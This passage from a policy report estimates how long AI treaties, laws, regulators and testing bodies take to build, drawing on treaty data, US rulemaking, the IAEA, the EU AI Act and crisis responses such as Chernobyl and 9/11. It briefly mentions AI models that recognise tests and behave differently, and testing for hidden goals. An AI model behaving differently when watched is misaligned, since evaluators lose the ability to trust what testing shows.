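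Guest makes several adjustments to the historical 4.5 years to reach a forecast of four. The largest is for fear, which should make leaders more eager to finish than in most past negotiations. Guest reduces this adjustment because even frightened governments may stall while they wait to learn which safety measures work. AI systems that are not dangerous could help find compromises, and work done beforehand could save a little more time. Other factors lengthen the forecast. AI is somewhat harder to verify than most weapons, states have made fewer agreements since the Cold War, and counting from the moment of awareness rather than the first meeting adds some months.

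Together, fear and the other adjustments take only about half a year off the average. Guest's 90% range is still wide, at two to eight years. Keeping the adjustments but leaving out the safeguards class would give a little under three years. A follow-up report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre gives one to two years as a first guess, but adopts Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had studied the matter in more depth. That first guess would be right only if fear sped up negotiations far more than Guest allows. We cannot tell from Guest's averages whether it does, because they mix urgent negotiations with leisurely ones. Treaties made just after a disaster may be a better guide.

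The four years also apply only if the two governments negotiate seriously, which Guest defines as wanting an agreement enough to eventually reach one unless a catastrophe or the point of no return comes first. Guest puts the chance of this at about 40%, based on two guesses multiplied together. The first is a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would informally agree on what they wanted, and the second is a 70% chance that serious talks with China would then begin.

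Both guesses assume that elites and the public in both countries have already had their risk awareness moment, and that people who work on AI policy out of concern for the long-term future push hard for the agreement. At least ten of them would have to work on it full time, and the field would have to accept some damage to its reputation. Even under these conditions, Guest thinks it more likely than not that serious negotiations won't happen.

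Guest's forecast for speed was nearly as pessimistic as the one in the argument from slow institutions, but Guest did not conclude that treaties were a waste of effort. In 2023, when the field had about a hundred people, Guest suggested that about eight of them work on international safety agreements over the following two years, mostly on research and concrete proposals. Campaigning for such an agreement would need 20 to 30 people.

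### From signature to entry into force

After signing a treaty, states still have to ratify it. According to *Delayed Ratification (2011)*, a treaty between two states enters into force once both have ratified it, while one among many states needs a larger number of ratifications, which the negotiators choose.

A treaty can enter into force quickly. States adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force less than eleven months later, on 4 November 2016, according to the treaty records of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. It helped that the agreement lets each country set its own emissions target, which gives a parliament little to object to. A limit on AI training would have to leave countries much less freedom.

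The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel, since it bans a whole class of weapons and provides for inspections of private factories. States signed it in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. The Bristol report cites it as a treaty whose inspectorate started work quickly, which is true counting from 1997 but not from the signature more than four years earlier. Trade agreements can take nearly as long. Konken and Lee found that Canada's usually take two to three years from signature to ratification.

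Some treaties never enter into force. By June 1968, states had lodged 179 multilateral treaties with the UN Secretary-General, and only 138 of them had entered into force, according to the Union of International Associations. Some of the other 41 were probably just new. But states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and it is still not in force thirty years later.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because its negotiators required 44 named states to ratify it first, so any one of them can hold it up. The United States and China signed in 1996 but have never ratified. Russia ratified but later withdrew its ratification, which *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties* (Vignoli and Onderco, 2024) treats as a sign of weakening commitment. An AI treaty could avoid this rule by taking effect with fewer members, as the Paris Agreement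 did. But a limit on AI training that took effect without the United States or China would miss most of the danger, so in practice each would still have a veto.

The test ban treaty also shows that states can build a verification system before a treaty enters into force. They created a preparatory commission in the year they signed, and it has since built a worldwide network of stations that can detect nuclear explosions. Most of the treaty's monitoring therefore works, although the treaty is not in force and on-site inspections cannot begin until it is. The parties to an AI treaty could likewise start building the means of verification on the day they sign.

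Guest gives a 70% probability that states would be following an AI agreement within six months of signing it. Guest is unsure of this forecast, saying that two more months of thought could move the probability to anywhere between 40% and 80%, and did not look into how long verification has taken to set up in the past. The chemical weapons and test-ban cases suggest that six months is optimistic unless the signatories are willing to start before they are legally bound. If the delay after signing were as long as it was for chemical weapons, an agreement that took four years to negotiate would take more than eight years in total to enter into force.

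### The negotiations that failed

Data on signed treaties leave out talks that collapsed, so estimates of a treaty's lead time based on them reflect only the attempts that worked. Guest searched hard for figures on how often proposed agreements get made, found none, and so based the 40% on judgment alone.

Failure rates are available for some narrower groups of negotiations. Konken found that 46% of the trade negotiations in the American and Canadian data failed, meaning that the parties had not met for at least 18 months and had announced no plan to meet in the next 12. Konken and Lee put the failure rate for investment treaties, which cover fewer issues, at about a third. Paul Poast's book *Arguing About Alliances* covers attempts between 1815 and 1945 to form military alliances involving at least one European state. Scott Wolford notes in a review of the book that half of the talks in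 Poast's sample failed (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Roundtable XII-7*).

So between half and two-thirds of these negotiations succeeded once they had begun. Guest's 70% is slightly higher, even though it must also account for the chance that talks with China never start. Fear could justify the higher estimate. Konken argues that trade talks fail more often now partly because failure matters less, as tariffs are already low and each country has many other agreements. Failure would seem to matter much more after a serious AI scare. But the alliance data weaken this argument, because states negotiating an alliance often feared a war, and half of them still failed to reach an agreement.

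Poast's explanation of those failures also fits AI. Potential allies usually reached agreement when they had similar ideas about whom to fight and how. When their ideas differed, talks were more likely to fail if a state had an attractive alternative, such as another ally or managing alone. In AI, the alternative to a treaty is to keep racing. A government that thinks it is winning has less reason to compromise, so a large lead for either country could make a treaty harder to reach.

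Failed talks also take time. Konken counts at least 161 years of failed negotiations in total. Across about thirty failures, that averages roughly five years each, compared with a median of 18 months for negotiating an agreement, although some of those years may have passed without any meetings. Other talks continue without a result. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, describe the Doha round of world trade talks as having dragged on for more than a decade with no end in sight. Tables of signed treaties omit such talks. If AI timelines are short, people relying on a treaty may therefore not find out that it has failed until it is too late to try anything else.

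Changes of leadership often cause negotiations to fail. In Konken's data, many of the American failures were negotiations that George W. Bush began but did not finish before leaving office, and Canada had a similar experience after Stephen Harper. A new leader may let talks lapse by moving staff elsewhere, without openly cancelling them. This is a particular problem for an agreement that takes four years, because every four-year period includes an American presidential election.

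Wolford points out that governments also select partners before talks begin, ruling out those who look unreliable. The recorded failure rates therefore describe pairs of states that thought a deal was worth attempting. A pair that distrusted each other as much as Washington and Beijing do might fail more often, or might never appear in the data.

### Agreements short of a treaty

These numbers all come from formal agreements, but states can also make informal ones. Guest estimates at least a 40% chance that an AI agreement would begin as something less formal than a treaty. The format Guest thinks most likely to work also begins informally, with the United States and its close allies agreeing on what they want before negotiating with China.

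Counts of informal agreements are rare, but Konken and Lee came across a similar kind of agreement while collecting their data. The United States has signed 54 "trade and investment framework agreements", which usually run to three to five pages and declare an intention to cooperate. Negotiators often finish them in one or two meetings. Konken and Lee found no failed attempts, but they were working from lists of completed agreements, which would not include failures.

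These agreements are quick because they require very little. The US government hoped that they would lead to deeper ones, but Konken and Lee find that they have provided very little foundation for that, particularly in South Asia and the Middle East. The United States and China might be able to issue a short joint statement on AI within weeks of a scare, but judging by this record, it would do little to bring inspections closer.

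An informal agreement can have substance and still avoid a slow ratification. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, but a president can enter some international agreements without a Senate vote. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement this way. Donald Trump withdrew from it, Joe Biden rejoined, and in January 2025 Trump ordered a second withdrawal. If a president accepted a limit on AI training this way, the limit could take effect much sooner than one set by treaty, but China would have to consider whether it would outlast the next US election.

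## How long laws, agencies and regulatory expertise have taken to build

A ratified treaty, like a licensing or disclosure law, needs domestic officials to carry it out. The best records of how long implementation takes cover American rulemaking, in which a federal agency turns a general law into specific requirements. An agency can start only after Congress has passed the law, so the time for rulemaking adds to the time Congress took.

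### Writing the rules

In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, measured how long 16 important rules took to make. It chose them at random from those that a handful of agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took about four years on average, and ranged from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all rules. It had to rely on case studies because the agencies kept so little data on how long their rules took.

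The average time to write a rule was about one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency and seven at the Food and Drug Administration, according to Towns (2009), a letter from the chairman of the House committee that had requested the study. The SEC is an independent agency, so the White House does not review its drafts. An AI regulator with the same independence might also write rules faster, but each average covers only four rules, and the SEC's may have been easier to write.

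Other counts are lower. The consumer group Public Citizen found that a rule with large economic effects takes about two and a half years from its first appearance on the government's list of planned rules, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The average was over four years when the agency asked for comments before drafting anything, as a new AI regulator would probably want to do. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of only 13 months and argues that long delays are a problem of particular agencies, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace-safety standards, and not of the whole government.

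GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolding, about 19 years. The average was 93 months, or seven years and nine months. OSHA took about 54 of those months to publish a proposal and 39 to finalize it. The average excludes unfinished standards, such as one on silica dust that OSHA had begun in 1997.

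OSHA is slow to set standards partly because the law requires it to show, industry by industry, that employers can meet a standard and afford it. Its staff gather the evidence by visiting workplaces, usually only where the employer agrees, and a survey takes at least a year to design and get approved. Officials and outside experts also blamed changing priorities and demanding courts. An AI regulator would have far fewer organizations to oversee, since a handful of companies build the most advanced models while OSHA oversees more than eight million worksites. But those companies have a lot of money at stake and good lawyers, so the regulator should expect to defend its rules in court.

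Congress can speed up standard-setting. For nine of the 58 standards, a statute or a court order set a timetable, and these took 55 months on average, which implies an average of about 100 months for the other 49. Some of the difference may arise because legislators set deadlines where the evidence is already good. At least three of the nine also skipped some of the usual steps. Even 55 months would take up nearly all of a five-year timeline.

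Making a rule quickly can also lead to its being overturned. The quickest of the 58 standards updated the exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals at once, and a court later struck down the entire standard.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

People who want an international AI agency often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. States approved its founding statute in October 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957, three years and eight months after his proposal.

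At that point the IAEA existed but had no way of inspecting anything. Its board adopted the first inspection rules in 1961, which covered only small reactors. Inspectors made their first visits in 1962, more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech. The board extended the rules to large reactors and fuel plants over the rest of the decade. The delay was partly political, because the Soviet Union distrusted inspections and opposed them until about 1963. The work went faster after it dropped its opposition.

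Those inspections could confirm that the nuclear material a country had declared was still in place, but they were not designed to find material it had hidden. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples from North Korea contradicted the country's declaration about its plutonium. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors much wider access in countries that accept it.

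It took under four years to found the IAEA, over eight to carry out an inspection, and nearly forty to catch a country that was hiding something. Inspectors enforcing an agreement to limit AI training would need to be able to detect concealment from early on, because the main fear is that somebody will train a dangerous system in secret. But the IAEA's founders didn't have a deadline of a few years, so its history is a better guide to the order in which an inspectorate acquires its abilities than to how fast it could acquire them.

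### Why expertise takes so long

A regulator with a law and a budget still has to find people who understand the technology. Each step takes time, and most can't begin until the previous one is finished.

Pay is the most obvious difficulty in hiring. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, was advertising salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000 in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn over $1 million. Britain's AI Security Institute pays up to £145,000 for all but its most senior posts, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Governments can therefore hire good staff on low pay, but only those who care about the work and can afford to do it.

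Hiring takes several months at the EU's AI Office, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. The office can employ only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Applications to be its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but Euronews (2025) reported in May that the post was still empty. Both that job and the job of heading the safety unit were vacant when Transformer looked into it that autumn.

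The office's total staff also grew more slowly than announced. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported the European Commission's announcement that more than 140 people would work there when it opened in June 2024. Over a year later it had a little more than 125. By 2026 it had over 140, with more than 40 working on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office...*. The office may also struggle to keep them. A recruitment notice from the EU AI Office (2026) offers one-year contracts that can be extended to six years at most, so anyone hired this way has to leave that job just as they become one of the office's most experienced people.

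Some of the new staff will need security clearance. Those who test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, for example, may have to compare its answers with classified information. Background checks for the highest clearances usually take months, and can take longer for people who have lived or worked in several countries, as many AI researchers have. New staff can do unclassified work while they wait.

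Regulators also need access to what they regulate. The agency that oversees American mines inspects every mine at least twice a year, and its officials told GAO that what the inspectors learn helps it write standards. OSHA has no such regular source of information and has to ask for visits. In AI, the British institute's researchers test the leading models but do not receive information about how the companies train them. The AI Office got the power to demand access to models only in August 2026, two years after it opened.

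Regulators get better by seeing many cases and finding out where they were wrong. Money can't speed this up much, because there are few cases to learn from. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, the director and chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30. Some of that experience also goes out of date. Once models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it, testers who learned on earlier models have to relearn part of the job.

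### The European AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released and without an AI disaster to prompt it. The EU published the final law in July 2024, more than three years later. The original proposal had not covered general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, and legislators used some of that time to add a chapter on them.

After publication, the rules were to be phased in. Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or mark exams, were also due in August 2026, with another year for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

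The EU has postponed those high-risk rules to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, because the detailed technical standards that were supposed to give companies a way to comply are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them. The bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. If the new dates hold, the Act will apply in full seven years and three months after the proposal.

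The postponement itself went quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. According to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, Parliament approved it on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member governments, approved it on 29 June. The postponement appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), nine days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

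The EU amended the Act in eight months, although the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* had predicted that this would be difficult. But the EU had a fixed deadline, and the amendment mostly gave companies more time, which few of them would oppose. The same law also banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, effective from December 2026, so the EU can add a narrow, popular prohibition just as quickly. Neither change is much evidence that it could impose costly new duties on AI developers in eight months.

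The delay was shorter for the most advanced models, which matter most to people worried about catastrophe. The EU took a little over five years to get from the proposal to enforceable duties for these models, and the postponement did not change that. In the meantime, developers had a voluntary code of practice to follow. Thirteen experts started work on it in September 2024, and about a thousand people commented. It missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 and came out that July, about ten months after work began.

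### Britain and the United States

Britain built its testing body much faster. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in June 2023 to lead a government AI taskforce, its parent department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its team had more than 50 years of such experience combined. This is a flattering measure, since a single senior recruit can add ten years to it. Hogarth (2024) gives better evidence in *AI Safety Institute*, reporting that by the following February, after almost eight months, the body had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before their release.

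Several things made this possible. The prime minister wanted it and lent it a senior official from Downing Street. It began with £100 million, about twice the AI Office's budget. It could pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical jobs. It didn't have to wait for Parliament, because the leading companies had agreed to let governments test their models.

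The institute now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Claude Mythos, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model.

Britain had people who could test a model within eight months, but after more than three years the institute still has no legal power to require access to one. Ilott and Leung wrote in late 2024 that the government planned to give the institute a basis in law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models or stop a dangerous one among the gaps in British law. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) warns that the institute depends on the companies' goodwill and that its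 way of working is under threat.

The American counterpart also started quickly. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023, named a director the following February, and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. By November, when it was about a year old, it had carried out several joint tests with the British.

The Trump administration changed the US AI safety center's name and purpose in 2025. In 2026 the center is due to receive about $10 million, a small fraction of its British counterpart's budget. In June a House committee approved a bill that would give it its first basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A month later its director resigned after three months in the job (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). By November it had no permanent head and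 had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting informally to the White House (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). A later government can weaken a body set up without a new law as easily as an earlier one created it.

### A convention, a state law and a standard

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, began studying a treaty on AI in 2019. Negotiations started in 2022, and the treaty opened for signature in September 2024, five years after the work began. The negotiations took about two and a half years, close to the average for treaties in general. The treaty is binding but requires fairly little. It lets each country choose how to apply its principles to private companies, and it creates no inspectors.

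California's disclosure law, SB 53, took the least time of the binding laws covered here. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. However, Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which the governor vetoed. Counting from the introduction of that bill, the process took nearly two years and produced a weaker law. SB 53 was also quick to put into practice because companies send their incident reports to an existing emergency-services office, so the state did not need a new regulator.

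The international (ISO) standard on AI risk management, at four to five years, was slower than SB 53 or either of the testing bodies.

| Institution | Attention | Decision | Legal text | Entry into force | Working capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | By 2020 | Proposal, April 2021 | July 2024 | August 2024; duties apply from February 2025 to August 2028 | Partial: enforcement for general-purpose models since August 2026; most standards unfinished |
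| UK AI Security Institute | Early 2023 | Taskforce, spring 2023 | None | Not needed | Testing by February 2024 |
| US counterpart | 2023 | November 2023 | None; bill in committee, June 2026 | Not needed | Testing by November 2024; since weakened |
| Council of Europe convention | 2019 | Negotiations begin, 2022 | Opened for signature, September 2024 | After five ratifications | Left to each country |
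| California's SB 53 | February 2024 (SB 1047) | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Reports go to an existing office |
| ISO standard on AI risk | Before drafting | Start of drafting | Four to five years later | Voluntary | When companies adopt it |

The dates for attention are rough, because concern about AI grew gradually.

The two testing bodies appeared within months because a few ministers could create them and nobody had to obey them. The AI Act, which gives officials power over companies, took years. The number of parties who have to agree seems to matter about as much as whether the result is compulsory, though six cases are too few to separate the two effects. The ISO standard has no legal force but was still slow, because experts from many countries had to agree on its wording. SB 53 took a year even though it is binding, because only one state had to agree to it.

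For someone with a short timeline, the British case suggests starting to hire before the law is ready. If training a good team takes two years and passing a licensing law takes four, doing both at once takes four years instead of six. The team may also help legislators write a better law. The risk is that the law never passes, leaving the government with expert staff who can describe a danger but can't do anything about it.

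### Acting under existing law

Governments can sometimes act on AI without a new institution, as Italy and the United States did by relying on existing laws and officials who already knew how to use them. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the main restrictions took effect within two weeks.

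But existing laws cover new dangers imperfectly. The Italian authority could act on privacy, but it would have had no obvious power over a model good at designing viruses. Laws that impose broad duties can cover more. American employers, for example, must keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards. OSHA had no standard on crowds, but in 2009 it used this duty against a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed an employee to death.

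Emergency powers can go unused. OSHA may immediately issue a temporary standard when workers are in grave danger, but GAO found that it had not done so since 1983 because it had trouble assembling the evidence the law requires. OSHA tried again during the Covid pandemic, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its broadest attempt, which required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested. An AI regulator with similar powers would need to have already hired people who could quickly show that a particular model was dangerous.

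## Case histories of institutions under crisis

Most of the lead times so far come from periods of little urgency, but the counterclaim is about crises. Five crises since 1962 are documented well enough to time the stages of the response. In most of them, governments agreed on a legal text of some kind within a year. They had staff and equipment ready that quickly only where much of the work was already done, or where the job was easy to learn.

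### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union took two days to notify the IAEA officially, and by then radiation had spread over much of Europe, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*. Western European governments were angry about the delay as well as the accident.

On 21 May, 25 days after the explosion, the IAEA's board decided to have government experts draft two treaties, one obliging states to report nuclear accidents that could spread radiation abroad and another making it easier for them to send each other equipment and specialists. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). States adopted the treaties on 26 September. The notification treaty entered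 into force on 27 October, six months after the accident, and the assistance treaty in February 1987.

The treaties entered into force quickly partly because each needed only three states to consent, and they were drafted quickly because the experts had existing guidelines to copy. In February 1982, the IAEA's board had asked for a study of mutual assistance, which led to the *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). Guidelines on reporting accidents followed a year later. Neither set was binding. From 1981 to 1984, the United States tried to persuade other countries to negotiate a binding treaty on emergency response, but many thought it would intrude on national matters. GAO reports that Chernobyl changed their minds. The assistance treaty entered into force ten months after the accident, five years after the board's request.

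The treaties required little of the states that joined them. They applied only after an accident and did nothing to make reactors safer. France and Italy complained that a country could still decide for itself whether a leak was significant enough to report, which might allow the same delay as at Chernobyl. The states with nuclear weapons kept nuclear weapons accidents out of the text, although they promised to report them voluntarily. In April 1987, with both treaties in force, the IAEA still had no detailed plan or budget for carrying them out, and its emergency unit had three people.

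Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted much more and proposed compulsory safety standards, checked by inspections. The United States and many others objected that these would infringe national sovereignty, cost too much and settle at the lowest common denominator. *New Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019) recounts that the IAEA's members supported a safety treaty only in 1991, after communism had fallen in Eastern Europe and people had begun to worry about the region's ageing reactors. States adopted the treaty in June 1994. *International convention on nuclear safety*, by Jankowitsch and Flakus, calls it the first international legal instrument to deal directly with the safety of nuclear power plants.

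The treaty that created a duty to prevent nuclear accidents entered into force on 24 October 1996, ten and a half years after Chernobyl, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*. A duty to report accidents had taken six months to establish after the same disaster. The 1996 treaty had no inspectors. Members write reports on their own plants and meet to review one another's.

### The Cuban missile crisis

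On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Over the next twelve days, the two governments came close to war while their messages took hours to encode, send and translate. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had his final offer read out on Moscow radio to save time.

In December 1962 the United States proposed a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in April 1963. They signed a short memorandum on 20 June, and the link began working on 30 August. Both governments were frightened, and neither needed its legislature's approval, but the link still took ten and a half months from the start of the crisis. Nearly six of those months passed before they agreed to have one. It therefore seems optimistic to expect an AI hotline within weeks of a first scare.

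The other result was the treaty of August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Negotiators finished it in Moscow in under two weeks, and it entered into force on 10 October, just under a year after the crisis began. But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over tests since 1958. The talks had stalled over underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would allow at most three.

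In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans and British offered a draft test-ban treaty that exempted underground tests. The Soviets turned it down, then accepted much the same deal a year later. The crisis seems to have made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener on an agreement that was already available, though public worry about radioactive fallout in many countries and Khrushchev's quarrel with China probably also contributed.

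Because the treaty left out underground tests, nobody had to solve the inspection problem. Each side could detect the other's tests in the atmosphere with equipment it already had. But the omission let both countries go on testing underground, and each exploded more bombs after the treaty than before it. A quick AI agreement might similarly cover enormous data centres that satellites can see and leave out research that they can't.

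### September 11

The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to new US law faster than any other crisis in this section except the financial one. On 26 October, 45 days after the attacks, President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers to search and eavesdrop. The Justice Department had wanted some of these powers for years, and Congress had refused several of them in the 1990s, so officials had earlier proposals to draw on. The FBI and other existing agencies could use the new powers at once.

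Before the September 11 attacks, airlines paid private contractors to screen passengers. A law of 19 November 2001 gave the job to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, and allowed it one year to put its own screeners in almost every commercial airport. The agency hired more than 50,000 people and met the deadline, fourteen months after the attacks.

The Transportation Security Administration is the best example in the five crises of a large institution built quickly and almost from scratch. It had money, a fixed deadline and hardly any opposition. But because of the haste, some screeners started work before their background checks were finished, and Congress had to give some airports extra time to install machines that scan luggage for explosives. One important weakness in the comparison with an AI regulator is that testing a frontier AI model for hidden goals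 takes longer to learn than screening passengers, which a recruit can learn in a few weeks.

The Department of Homeland Security shows how long it can take to reorganise existing institutions. President Bush proposed the department in June 2002, after first resisting the idea. Congress passed the law that November, and most of the 22 agencies joined on 1 March 2003, less than eighteen months after the September 11 attacks. Getting them to work as one department took far longer. Congress's auditors put the merger on their list of high-risk government programmes in 2003, and parts of the department's management were still on the list twenty years later.

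Joining the Department of Homeland Security could also make an agency worse at its old job. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, lost money and influence when it moved into the department, which was built to stop terrorists. It then responded badly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and Congress reorganised it again the next year. Merging existing offices into an AI agency after a disaster would probably also make them work less well for a time.

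### The financial crisis

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. On 3 October, Congress authorised the Treasury to spend $700 billion to rescue the financial system, and by 28 October the Treasury had put money into the largest banks. The response took 43 days to go from the shock to working capacity, the shortest time of any in this section.

Banks had been in serious trouble since August 2007, almost fourteen months before the rescue law passed, so the eighteen days between Lehman's failure and the law give a misleading picture of how quickly governments noticed the danger. In April 2008, Treasury officials wrote a plan for emergency intervention, which they nicknamed "Break the Glass". Even after Lehman failed, the House of Representatives voted down the first version of the bill. Share prices fell sharply the same day, and the House passed a revised bill four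 days later.

International bodies responded to the 2008 financial crisis within months. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in November 2008 and set up the Financial Stability Board in April 2009 to watch for risks to the world's financial system. The Board was largely the existing Financial Stability Forum with more members and a broader mandate. It needed no treaty and cannot compel its members to do anything.

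The rules that would cost banks money took much longer. The G20 promised tougher requirements in September 2009, and the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators, published them as Basel III in December 2010, 27 months after Lehman failed. Basel III requires banks to fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. Countries started to phase it in during 2013. The committee finished the last part only in December 2017, and Britain has scheduled most of that part for January 2027, more than 18 years after Lehman's failure.

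The long phase-in was partly deliberate. If every bank had raised capital at once in 2010, lending might have fallen in the middle of a recession. But the delay also gave banks time to lobby, and as memories of the crisis faded, governments became more willing to listen. AI developers would have at least as much reason to ask for a long phase-in, and after a few years they might have a good chance of getting one.

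### COVID-19

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. Governments in Europe and America wasted much of the next six weeks, then acted very fast. The British Parliament passed a long emergency powers law in less than a week, and it took effect on 25 March.

Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, ten months after the declaration. New vaccines had usually taken many years. Researchers could go faster because they had spent decades on the underlying method and had studied related viruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003. Governments also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed the trial data as they came in. This case gives some support to a lab-centred strategy because companies did most of the building, though they relied on public money and on regulators whose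 approval people trusted.

By contrast, the international response was slow. WHO's members decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021, 22 months after WHO declared COVID-19 a global health emergency. They took more than three years to agree on one, adopting the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. According to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026), the talks succeeded only because the negotiators left out a key part.

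The missing part is an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that come from studying them. Reuters' *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen sharing dispute* (2026) explains that the agreement cannot take effect without this annex. States cannot sign the agreement yet either. They missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex and extended it to May 2027, or to an earlier special session if possible, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026).

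The dispute is about what countries get in exchange for their samples. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African states want pathogen access and benefit-sharing to be given equal weight. Under their proposal, samples and data would remain with the countries or regions that supplied them, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them.

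The urgency had largely gone by then. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that after the September 2026 session, some delegations saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. In November, members repeated their commitment to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). If they succeed, states will be able to start signing the agreement more than seven years after the emergency began.

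WHO members had more success amending a treaty they already had, the International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report outbreaks. They adopted the amendments in June 2024, and these took effect in September 2025. That was still slow for a response to a pandemic, but the new pandemic agreement has yet to take effect.

### How long each stage took

The times below are measured from the Chernobyl explosion, the day Kennedy learned of the missiles, the September 11 attacks, Lehman's failure and WHO's declaration of an emergency.

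| Response | Attention | Decision | Legal text | Entry into force | Working capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification treaty | 2 days | 25 days | 5 months | 6 months | Incomplete after a year |
| Nuclear safety treaty | 2 days | 5 years | 8 years | 10½ years | 13 years (first review meeting) |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Within a week | 6 months | 8 months | 8 months | 10½ months |
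| Partial test ban | Within a week | 8 months | 9½ months | 12 months | Existing detectors |
| Patriot Act | Same day | About a week | 45 days | 45 days | Existing agencies |
| Federal airport screening | Same day | 16 days | 69 days | 69 days | 14 months |
| Department of Homeland Security | Same day | 9 months | 14 months | 16 months | Many years |
| US bank rescue | Same day | Days | 18 days | 18 days | 43 days |
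| Financial Stability Board | Same day | 2 months | 6½ months | No treaty needed | 9 months |
| Basel III | Same day | 12 months | 27 months | From 4 years; last part over 18 in Britain | As countries apply it |
| British emergency powers | About 6 weeks | About 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | Existing authorities |
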